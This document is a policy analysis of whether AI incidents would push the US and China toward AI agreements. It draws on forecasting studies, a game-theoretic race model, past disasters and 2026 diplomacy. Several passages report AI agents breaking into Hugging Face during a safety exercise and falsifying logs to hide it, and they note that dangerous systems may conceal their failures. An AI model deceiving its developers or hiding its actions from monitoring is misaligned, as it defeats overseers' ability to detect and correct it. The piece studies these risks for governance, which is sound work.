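The experts in the extinction study seem to share the pessimism. Five of them forecast how the probability of human extinction would change if, by 2030, AI systems had locked many people out of their bank accounts, out of an election or off the internet. On average, the event would have nearly doubled their forecast. Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, found this surprising. An incident suggests that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it could also frighten them into dealing with the danger,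 and Aldred thought it was far from obvious which effect would be larger. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

### The incidents of 2026

The summer 2026 break-in at US-based Hugging Face meets Paul Triolo's suggested standard for using the US–China incident channel, but that summer's breach of the Australian health portal does not, because Triolo was describing unauthorised access to websites in the US or China. The break-in probably also satisfies another of McCaslin and colleagues' questions, which asked whether, by 2030, a system from a leading AI company would do something unintended and an inquiry would find that it had, or might have, deceived its developers. Concealment counts as deception, and VOA reported that the agents at Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. Superforecasters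 had given such an event a 32% chance and the experts 66%.

Neither incident came close to LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion. Anyone scoring the workshop's 80% forecast would have to decide whether a break-in that killed nobody counts as a disaster.

The US government had started to react before the break-in, in response to what a model could do rather than to any harm. In the spring, the AI company Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model because of security concerns. By early May the administration was considering a government review of new models before release (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*). On 12 June it ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order may reduce misuse, but it also keeps American capabilities away from China,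 as a government in an AI race would do.

The break-in followed in July. On 20 September, Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel later that week. The incidents may have sped up the agreement, but it might well have happened anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander described a "growing chorus" for cooperation with China two months before the break-in.

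Both governments did more at home. AI companies joined a White House accord that commits them to finding and fixing safety problems. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that the accord does not require companies to report those problems to regulators and seems to leave most of the testing to the companies. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of AI breaches and attacks, but it is not a regulator and can only make recommendations. Two relevant bills have stalled in Congress. China's internet regulator, which faces no such obstacle, recently told developers to run safety tests, make their models traceable and guard against loss of control.

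This is roughly what forecasters would have expected. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The June order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models. That 50% is two or three times the chance Metaculus forecasters gave to a US–China treaty by then. Unlike a treaty, restrictions on a government's own companies don't require it to trust anyone abroad.

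Washington also continued to treat China as the danger after the incidents. In November the US and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to China-related risks, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

### Where the path from incident to agreement breaks

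For an incident to produce an agreement, governments have to notice it, accept that AI caused it and take it as a sign of worse to come. The US and China both have to feel threatened, and somebody has to have a proposal ready while leaders are still willing to act. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 33%. At 70% each, it would be 17%. A very large disaster would make several steps close to certain at once, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the combined probability falls when an outcome requires five steps that are each likely.

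Governments might not even notice a major incident. The falsified logs are one reason, and another is that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but a government that relies on voluntary disclosure may hear about an incident only when the victim complains. Triolo told VOA that the US and China would each need reporting rules for their own companies before either could notify the other. They would also have to agree how serious an incident must be to require notification. The incidents that governments do see may not be the most important ones, because, as Aldred notes, the most dangerous AI systems will probably be good at avoiding failures that would give them away.

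Attributing the harm is harder. LEAP's forecasters most often expected major harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. After a power cut, investigators would have to separate the AI system's mistake from poor maintenance or an operator who ignored an alarm, and the companies involved would have strong reasons to blame one another. After a cyberattack, the victim would first suspect a foreign government. A panel of experts can settle attribution for a forecasting question, but a president would have to respond long before such a panel reported.

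The US is also short of people to investigate. Its main agency for testing AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Lee and Hedlin. American developers released 59 notable models last year, compared with one from British developers. China has no single agency of this kind and splits oversight between its internet regulator and several ministries.

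Officials who accept that AI was responsible can still treat the incident as a one-off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a safety exercise, so officials could easily conclude that OpenAI ran a bad test and should run better ones. How people read an incident depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. In the extinction study, an incident of AI deception would have tripled the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk on average, while the experts, who were already worried, would barely have changed theirs. This is mildly encouraging, since most heads of government probably hold views closer to the superforecasters'. But the superforecasters' average forecast of extinction was only 0.25%, and a leader whose estimate tripled to 0.75% might reasonably carry on as before.

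Both governments also have to feel threatened by the same event. To Beijing, an American company's agents breaking into an AI platform looks like an American problem, and perhaps a reassuring one. Harm that crosses borders would be more persuasive. MacCarthy and Schonander give the example, borrowed from two academics, of a cyberattack that shuts down much of China's manufacturing and disrupts the world economy as Covid-19 did. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) urges both governments to think of AI as a shared danger of this kind. But a large cyberattack looks much like a deliberate attack by a rival until somebody proves that no one ordered it. If the proof took weeks, the two countries might retaliate against each other in the meantime.

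Finally, leaders in a hurry will use proposals that already exist. The workshop participants expected a shock to revive proposals that had seemed too extreme, but someone must already have written them in enough detail to sign. In September 2026 the incident line was ready. A limit on training runs would have needed an agreed threshold and a way to check it, and Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take both countries a long time. The 2026 incidents were noticed and attributed, but they seem to have gone no further, because neither government was frightened enough to want more than a hotline and nobody had prepared anything stronger.

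McCaslin and colleagues nearly asked forecasters about this path directly. One expert they interviewed imagined a major AI disaster that led to very strong coordination between the US, China and others. The team turned this into a question about whether, by 2050, both countries would belong to an international body that promotes standards for AI development and verifies that members follow them. But the question's criteria don't mention a disaster, so it would resolve as yes even if the two governments set up the body without one. The team also left the question out of the main survey.

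### Would a warning shot slow the race?

Leaders might understand an incident perfectly and still race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. With probability π the system does what its makers intended and produces a prize worth V. The country that deployed second gets a share S of the prize, which Tan assumes is close to zero, and the first gets the rest. Otherwise the system causes a disaster that costs each country D. Deploying costs I. The expected payoffs are:

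Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country deploys when going first is better for it than coming second. A country that waits suffers just as much if its rival's system fails, so the disaster term is the same in both cases and cancels. The country therefore deploys once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large the disaster would be.

If I is 10, π is 50% and S is zero, each country will deploy once the prize is worth more than 20. Suppose the prize is worth 80 and both countries think they would lose 50 in a disaster. The expected payoff is +5 for going first and −25 for coming second. If a warning shot then convinces them that they would lose 100, those payoffs fall to −20 and −50. Coming second is still worse, so they keep racing even though the winner now expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and it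 widens as D, the loss from a disaster, rises.

A warning shot can even speed up the race if each country believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose each puts its own chance of success at 50% and the other's at 40%. If a disaster would do 50 units of harm, each will deploy for any prize worth more than 10. If it would do 100, each will deploy for any prize, because stopping the other from going first has become so valuable. Bessent uses a version of this reasoning when he argues that American laboratories must stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models.

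The model's weakness is its assumption that if one country waits, its rival deploys anyway. This leaves out a mutual pause, which can be added to the example with a payoff of zero for both countries. Before the warning shot, each country would break the pause even if it were certain the other would keep it, because breaking it has a payoff of +5. After the warning shot, breaking it has an expected payoff of −20, so each country would prefer to keep the pause as long as it trusts the other to do the same. With exactly the payoffs that Tan uses for deploying, the warning shot therefore makes it possible for a mutual pause to last.

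Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence supports the same conclusion. A country that holds back from a nuclear first strike stays safe, so the prize needed to justify a strike rises with the damage a war would do. When S is zero, the formula is the same as the condition for deploying AGI to have a positive expected payoff, and the two cases differ only in what happens to the country that waits.

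An earlier model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, gave a more hopeful result. In it, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from an AI disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the countries in that model are deciding whether to start a race, whereas the real ones are already racing and each must assume that the other will accelerate. That is a fair description of 2026, but negotiators would be trying to change that assumption. Tan's model is therefore better evidence that neither country will slow down alone than that they could not agree to slow down together.

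Tan is sceptical of voluntary pauses because they don't change the payoffs, but accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change them. Governments could do so by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 100, that share would have to be about 45% for the countries to wait as long as they should, and it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that. Monitoring would help for a while, since a country that can see its rival is years from deploying has no need to rush. Near the end it could backfire, because a country that sees it is about to lose might deploy an unsafe system first.

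The assumption that the winner takes everything also makes the race look harder to stop than it may be. It is very uncertain whether a seven-month lead would bring total dominance. If the loser could expect 40% of the prize, neither country in the example would deploy until the prize reached 100, so there would be no race at 80.

The other is that a warning shot changes only what people believe about D, the cost of a disaster. An incident such as the Hugging Face break-in has more to do with π, because it shows how poorly developers control their systems. If both countries cut their estimate of π from 50% to 25%, the prize needed to start a race would double from 20 to 40. With a prize of 80, they would still race if each expected the other to. But going first would now have an expected payoff of −27.5 even if a disaster cost only 50, so both would again prefer a pause they could trust.

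Events so far fit Tan's account reasonably well, since Washington kept restricting China's access to AI while it negotiated a hotline. But they fit a simpler explanation equally well, which is that incidents that killed nobody may have given neither government much reason to change its estimate of D or π.

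## What past disasters did and did not produce

People who expect a disaster to bring an AI agreement usually have a precedent in mind, most often Chernobyl or the ozone hole. Governments signed treaties after both, but both times they had started work years earlier, and the Chernobyl treaties set no limits. The six events below come up most often in discussions of AI. The intervals run from the event to the agreement.

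| Event | What governments agreed | Interval | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963; partial nuclear test ban, August 1963 | About 8 and 9 months | Frightened leaders; test-ban talks since 1958 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | No treaty | None | Little radiation escaped, and the US could fix its own rules |
| Ozone hole, reported May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2 years 4 months | A framework treaty existed, and industry expected to sell substitutes |
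| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions, on notification and on assistance, September 1986 | 5 months | Fallout crossed borders, and draft rules existed |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Non-binding action plan, September 2011 | 6 months | Notification rules already existed, and states resisted stricter ones |
| Covid-19, an international emergency from January 2020 | Pandemic agreement, May 2025, without the US | 5 years 4 months | Disputes over the virus's origin and over sharing vaccines |

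### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. About 140,000 people left the area, although the plant released very little radiation. American regulators rewrote their rules on operator training and emergency planning, and nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Other governments sent observers and asked for the American reports, but they had little reason to want a treaty because the accident had harmed nobody abroad and the US could correct the failures alone.

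The accident did lead the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to rethink how countries should warn each other. Experts who met there in June 1982 recommended that neighbouring states agree in advance which accidents to report. A second group, with American and Soviet members, worked out the details in May 1984, and the agency published them as the non-binding *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985).

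A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. On 21 May the IAEA's board called for two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on providing assistance afterwards. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states started drafting on 21 July and finished on 15 August. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* gives the drafting time as five weeks, but by the official dates it was less than four. The agency's members adopted both texts on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

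The drafters were quick partly because they could copy from the earlier guidelines. The board had told them to take these into account (IAEA, 1986). Under the guidelines, an accident is reportable if radioactive material might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance", and the notification convention uses the same phrase. Both documents also list much the same information to report, including the nature of the accident, the weather data needed to forecast the spread and any protective measures taken. The notification convention took more than four years, counting from the experts' meeting in June 1982.

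The early notification convention also required very little of its members. Three states were enough to bring it into force, and any member can leave on a year's notice. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that it left out nuclear weapons and that the five nuclear-armed states only pledged to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour. Countries could still run any reactor they liked, including those of Chernobyl's design. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties.

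Fukushima was the clearest test of whether a nuclear accident could produce limits on nuclear power, and governments refused them. A tsunami disabled the Japanese power station in March 2011, and the accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. The IAEA still existed and nobody doubted the cause, yet governments agreed only on a voluntary action plan. Switzerland then proposed a binding amendment to the existing Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have set design standards for new plants and pushed owners to upgrade old ones. The United States and others opposed it, and in February 2015 the treaty's members settled for a non-binding declaration.

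### The ozone hole, Covid-19 and Cuba

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer. Governments decided in 1981 to draft a treaty. The IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* recounts that the resulting Vienna Convention of March 1985 disappointed many people because it covered research and monitoring but had no controls. Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits the Vienna Convention with making a quick response possible, because it had already given the UN's environment programme the power to start talks on regulation. Those talks opened in December 1986 and took nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). They produced the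 Montreal Protocol, which committed its members to halving their use of the main CFCs.

The ozone hole may have mattered less to the Montreal Protocol than people commonly think. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks, and that it could have had natural causes. Benedick (2005) added that the models of the time predicted no global depletion for at least twenty years at existing emissions. Proof that CFCs had caused the hole came only in March 1988, six months after the signing, and Benedick says governments then moved quickly to strengthen the treaty. As a negotiator, he had some reason to play up what diplomacy achieved without proof, and frightening pictures of the hole could have moved voters before scientists had explained it. But industry's position had also changed. DuPont, the largest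 producer of CFCs, began to support international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes.

Covid-19 did far more harm than any other event in the table and led to the slowest agreement. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate in December 2021, nearly two years into the pandemic, and adopted a text in May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. Governments were still arguing over whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, and poorer countries remembered that rich ones had bought up the early vaccines. The negotiators left the hardest question, how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the profits from them, to an annex that governments had to agree on before anyone could sign. The much smaller SARS outbreak of 2003 had led to stronger reporting rules within two years because the WHO already had regulations to revise.

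The Cuban missile crisis is the strongest evidence that a near miss can produce limits. The hotline set up afterwards between Washington and Moscow was new, but negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and were stuck on how many inspections each side would allow on its territory. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain got round the problem by banning only tests in the air, in space and under water, which sensors could detect from a distance. Underground tests stayed legal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no clear violation of any test-ban treaty. But the two superpowers each carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before it. China refused to sign, and exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

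### Notice comes more easily than limits

Only two agreements in the table, the Montreal Protocol and the test ban, clearly limit what governments or companies may do. The hotline and the notification convention cover only how governments inform each other.

A government that signs a notification rule has to do almost nothing until something goes wrong. It keeps its reactors or its missiles, and it gets a warning if a neighbour has an accident. A limit means giving up money or power from the day it takes effect, and it rewards anyone who cheats. That is probably why the Chernobyl conventions took five months while the test-ban talks took five years. Both limits in the table came out of discussions that were well under way before the shock, and both left their members another way to get what they wanted. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and weapons designers could test underground.

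An AI agreement might be reached in the same way. Finke's cap on training computation would still let developers improve their algorithms, so it would be easier to sign but less useful, much like a test ban that permitted underground tests.

The closest AI equivalent of the Chernobyl conventions is the US–China incident channel, and even a binding version of it would not be a substantive agreement. Forecasters should therefore give separate probabilities for better incident reporting and for a substantive agreement on limits after a disaster. Chernobyl is evidence about incident reporting, so it doesn't support a high probability of a substantive agreement. Reasonable estimates might be 70% for better incident reporting and 15% for a substantive agreement.

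### Five conditions, and how AI scores on them

These cases suggest five conditions that help turn a shock into an international agreement: an institution that the rivals already trust can call a meeting and draft a text, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments want compatible things, and somebody has a workable solution ready. This idea owes a lot to the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics briefly coincide.

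The scores below are rough judgements.

| Case | Trusted institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned politics | Ready solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | No | Yes | Threatened | Yes | Yes |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not until 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Partly |
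| Covid-19 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| AI in December 2026 | No | Sometimes | Small so far | Weak | Partly |

Aligned politics matches all six outcomes, but the match is suspect because the easiest way to tell whether governments wanted compatible things is to look at whether they agreed. The condition therefore partly restates the result. The other four conditions can be judged before the outcome is known, but they fit less well. A trusted institution was present in all three cases where the major powers failed to reach a binding agreement, and absent from the Cuban case, where they succeeded. The ozone negotiators reached an agreement without a proven cause. With five conditions and six cases, several other explanations would fit just as well.

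Even so, the conditions are a sensible checklist. AI has no institution like the IAEA, which in 1986 was 29 years old, had both superpowers as members and employed both treaty drafters and reactor experts. The US–China dialogue is a meeting between governments, with no such staff. Building an AI version of the IAEA would not fully solve the problem either. Critics cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) point out that the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules and that AI may develop faster than any institution can respond.

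Investigators traced the Hugging Face break-in to particular agents, but the causes of military incidents are less clear. In February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing 168 people by Iran's count. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that blamed an AI targeting system using old data, which still listed the school as a military site. Officials could disagree about whether this was an AI disaster or the fault of whoever failed to update the data or the officers who relied on it.

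People who agree on the facts of a disaster may still disagree about its lesson. A commenter on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* passes on the writer Gwern Branwen's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Every government in Europe drew roughly the same conclusion from radiation over Sweden, but officials can easily dismiss an AI break-in as a one-off.

AI has already caused small-scale harm across borders, as in the breach of the Australian health portal. A failure in finance or a shared power grid could easily meet this condition in full.

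The politics are weaker. Washington and Beijing are talking, but neither has offered to slow its own developers in return for the other doing so. After the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, governments agreed that the bomb was terrible but disagreed about who should give up what. The American plan for international control failed in 1946, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. Some critics in the nuclear-analogy literature overstate the unity of the response to Hiroshima when they contrast it with today's disagreement about AI risk.

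Other countries could go ahead alone. Wan and colleagues favour this for autonomous weapons, following the example of the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The 111 states that signed the ban had abandoned a forum where any country could block progress. The United States, Russia and China did not join, so an AI treaty made the same way would not be a substantive agreement.

AI policy has more ready-made solutions to draw on than it did a few years ago. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty with commentary, for governments that have already accepted the danger. It leaves many details for later, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection arrangements to be settled between the IAEA and each country, and it predicts that governments would split its contents among several agreements. The draft is a useful start,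 but it comes from researchers and has yet to be tested in negotiations between the US and China, whereas American and Soviet experts had helped write the guidelines that became the notification convention.

### Treaties that came before the disaster

Governments have sometimes banned things before they caused any harm. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to keep military bases and nuclear explosions off the continent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons, and a protocol of 1995 bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because Japan had attacked Chinese cities with plague during the Second World War, but that was nearly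 thirty years before the convention, and no recent attack prompted it.

None of these treaties made its members give up much. Nobody had a valuable military base in Antarctica. Missiles on the ground were cheaper and easier to control than bombs in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty left military satellites alone. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile that could enter orbit, but it stayed within the letter of the treaty by designing the missile to come down before completing a circuit. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969 because it had decided that its nuclear weapons were deterrent enough. The ban on blinding lasers let armies keep the lasers they used for aiming and measuring distance.

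The two polar regions make a good comparison because the same superpowers faced similar ice and darkness in both. Young (1989), in *The Arctic in World Affairs*, explains that submarines and bombers were relatively safe from detection in the Arctic, and that the region supplied more than a fifth of American crude oil. He therefore thought plans to demilitarise it on the Antarctic model had poor prospects. His account fits the simple explanation that governments give up what they don't need, though the regions also differ in that states own the land in the Arctic and people live there.

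A treaty without checks may not stop a government that wants what it has promised to give up. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and no inspection system followed. Negotiators later spent years on one, but their talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, an episode that *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) also cites. Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40% have no oversight.

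Advanced AI looks much more like the Arctic than the Antarctic. Both governments expect it to make them richer and stronger, and companies have already spent heavily on it. This history gives some hope for narrow bans on uses that neither military wants, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but much less for limits on development. It also suggests acting early, because an activity is easiest to give up before anyone depends on it.

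China's record with these treaties is another reason for caution. The People's Republic joined the Antarctic, space and biological weapons treaties only in the 1980s, long after other countries had negotiated them. Of the four agreements, China was involved from the start only in the laser ban, which is also the narrowest.

### What a list of famous disasters cannot show

The evidence so far consists of cases that people remember, which are a poor basis for estimating a probability. Suppose there have been 40 serious disasters since 1945, six of which led to international limits. Suppose also that writers on AI remember four of those six, because the treaties made them famous, and two of the other 34. They would estimate from the cases they remember that disasters produce limits two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 15%.

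Deliberately including both successes and failures helps explain why some shocks lead to treaties, but it can't show how often they do, because whoever made the list decided how many of each to include. Broader lists can have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects cases from the history of many technologies, and says that nobody checked whether some of its sources were representative of the wider literature.

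Two of the six events in the table led to limits. Even if the six were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%, at 95% confidence. The four treaties that preceded disasters are no better as a sample, because nobody compiles lists of dangers that produced neither a disaster nor a treaty, and most research on international institutions has studied the ones that governments managed to create. Better relations also led to Cold War arms treaties without a nuclear war, and those treaties required governments to give up more. A list of bans that required them to give up little therefore understates what governments can do before a disaster.

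Starting from treaties rather than disasters would avoid some of this. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, that came from a database at Uppsala University, so nobody picked them for how memorable they were. Someone could note which of them followed a disaster. Wan and colleagues did their analysis at a two-day research event and looked only at how members check compliance.

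The share of treaties that follow disasters differs from the share of disasters that lead to treaties. Suppose researchers track many dangers and divide their histories into 1,000 five-year periods, 50 of which open with a disaster. Governments sign treaties in 20 periods, including four that opened with a disaster. Then 80% of treaties come without a disaster, and 92% of disasters are not followed by one. Yet a treaty is nearly five times as likely in a period that opens with a disaster (4 in 50, or 8%) as in one that doesn't (16 in 950, or 1.7%).

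A fair sample would include every disaster above a fixed threshold of harm, regardless of what governments did next. The study would also need a deadline, such as five years, and a definition of success that distinguished paying attention to a danger from imposing limits on it. It would have to include comparable periods without disasters to show whether the disasters made any difference. No published study appears to have done this for international agreements.

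The closest evidence concerns national policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the floods, storms and other natural disasters that 85 countries suffered between 2007 and 2011 with later changes in their policies for reducing disaster risk. Governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning. About three-quarters of the countries improved over the period, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve more than the others, and if anything improved slightly less. The result held whether the team measured deaths, people affected, economic losses or the number of events, and after adjusting for countries' incomes and starting scores.

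This is strong evidence against the idea that disasters generally bring reform, but it bears only loosely on AI. The governments were grading themselves, and they already knew about floods, so another flood taught them little, whereas an AI catastrophe would be new. The study also defines "severe" by each country's own standards. Australia scored nearly three times its long-term average for deaths with 21 fatalities, a much smaller shock than people have in mind when they predict a treaty. On the other hand, each of these governments could have acted without having to trust a rival. If bad years did not produce better policy even then, a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect more from two rivals after an AI disaster, such as a draft that both have already worked on.

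## If relations between the US and China improve

Rivals on good enough terms to negotiate can also draft an agreement without a disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to two of their most important limits on nuclear missiles in 1972 and 1987, both during thaws. US–China relations improved in 2026, at least between the two leaders, but the only results on AI so far are a dialogue, a planned incident channel and some promises about human control. Either relations haven't improved enough, or better relations alone don't lead to limits on AI.

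### How to tell that relations have improved

A forecaster cannot condition on "better relations" until somebody says how to recognise them. Four possible measures give different answers for 2026.

| Measure | Reading for 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings between the leaders | Three by November, a fourth due on 14–15 December | Cheap to hold, and dependent on two people |
| Military talks | Two working-group meetings and the annual maritime safety talks | Show that channels are open, not that either side will give anything up |
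| Trade truce | Runs until 10 January 2027 | Extended by only two months last time |
| Controls on chips, computing power and minerals | Washington tightened its controls in November | Might stay tight even if both sides wanted an AI agreement |

Relations got worse in 2026 by the last measure, but the year was the best on record by the first. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

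The military talks are a useful sign of the state of relations, because China has called them off when relations were bad. It suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2024. In November 2026, officers from both countries met in Shanghai to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

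Researchers sometimes combine such signs into an index by scoring news events from hostile to friendly. For November 2026, the index might average a presidential hug with new chip controls and show no change, which would hide that the leaders and their ministries were moving in opposite directions.

A usable definition of a thaw should also exclude any AI agreement, since otherwise it would include part of the outcome it is supposed to predict. A *strict* test could require that, before any substantive agreement, there are twelve months in which neither government adds restrictions on the other's access to chips, computing power, AI models or critical minerals, and the AI dialogue meets at least twice. 2026 fails this test, but by September it had met a *loose* test, which requires the leaders to meet at least twice in a year.

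### Two years of AI diplomacy

The Geneva talks of May 2024 produced no joint statement. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter article, credits the Geneva talks with this affirmation. The talks may have helped, but American officials had also been publicly asking China for such a promise.

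The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. In the meantime, Donald Trump returned to office and the two countries fought a trade war. Their first joint statement on AI therefore did not lead directly to a second.

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended the freeze. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent counted the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements, and wanted to use them to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, suggested a broader agenda when he said the two countries should check their brakes before setting off. Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen to begin.

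The first round took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington on 20–23 September, led by Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two sides exchanged views on AI's risks and benefits. In the trade talks, they also agreed on an incident channel and another round by the end of November. Neither government appears to have published anything more about what they discussed.

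Diplomats and national security officials ran the Geneva talks. Putting trade negotiators in charge ties AI to a process both leaders care about, but a quarrel over tariffs or soybeans could then interrupt the AI talks.

The governments' accounts of the September summit differ slightly. Berkowitz reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for the technology. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", a polite way of not adopting it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In its account of the leaders' meeting, the Chinese government also said that AI "must be kept under human control" (War on the Rocks quotes both texts).

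The difference in names would matter more in a treaty. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" (SI) for systems far more capable than people at almost everything, but the White House uses it for AI in general. Depending on the definition, a rule about "SI incidents" might cover every chatbot or no existing system.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against overestimating how far their interests coincide. If officials do compare testing methods, they will be sharing technical work for the first time in these talks, but they will still not be agreeing to any limits.

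Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described their understanding on military AI to CNBC, saying in a single sentence both that humans must be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes and that AI must not act alone in "major" military actions. The first version could rule out missile defences that fire automatically because a person would be too slow, while the second might allow almost anything short of starting a war. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems.

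The 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons, but its wording is public. Forecasters have only Bessent's description of the 2026 understanding, which may be much broader. They should probably treat the understanding as a sign of what the leaders are willing to discuss.

By early December, neither government appears to have announced a result from the AI talks due on 27 November or confirmed that they took place.

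### What has not improved

Shortly before the Beijing summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing blocked Meta from buying an AI agent company with Chinese founders, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. American developers commonly complain about *distillation*, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. This can reproduce much of an expensive system's ability at far lower cost. A month after the summit, Washington suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

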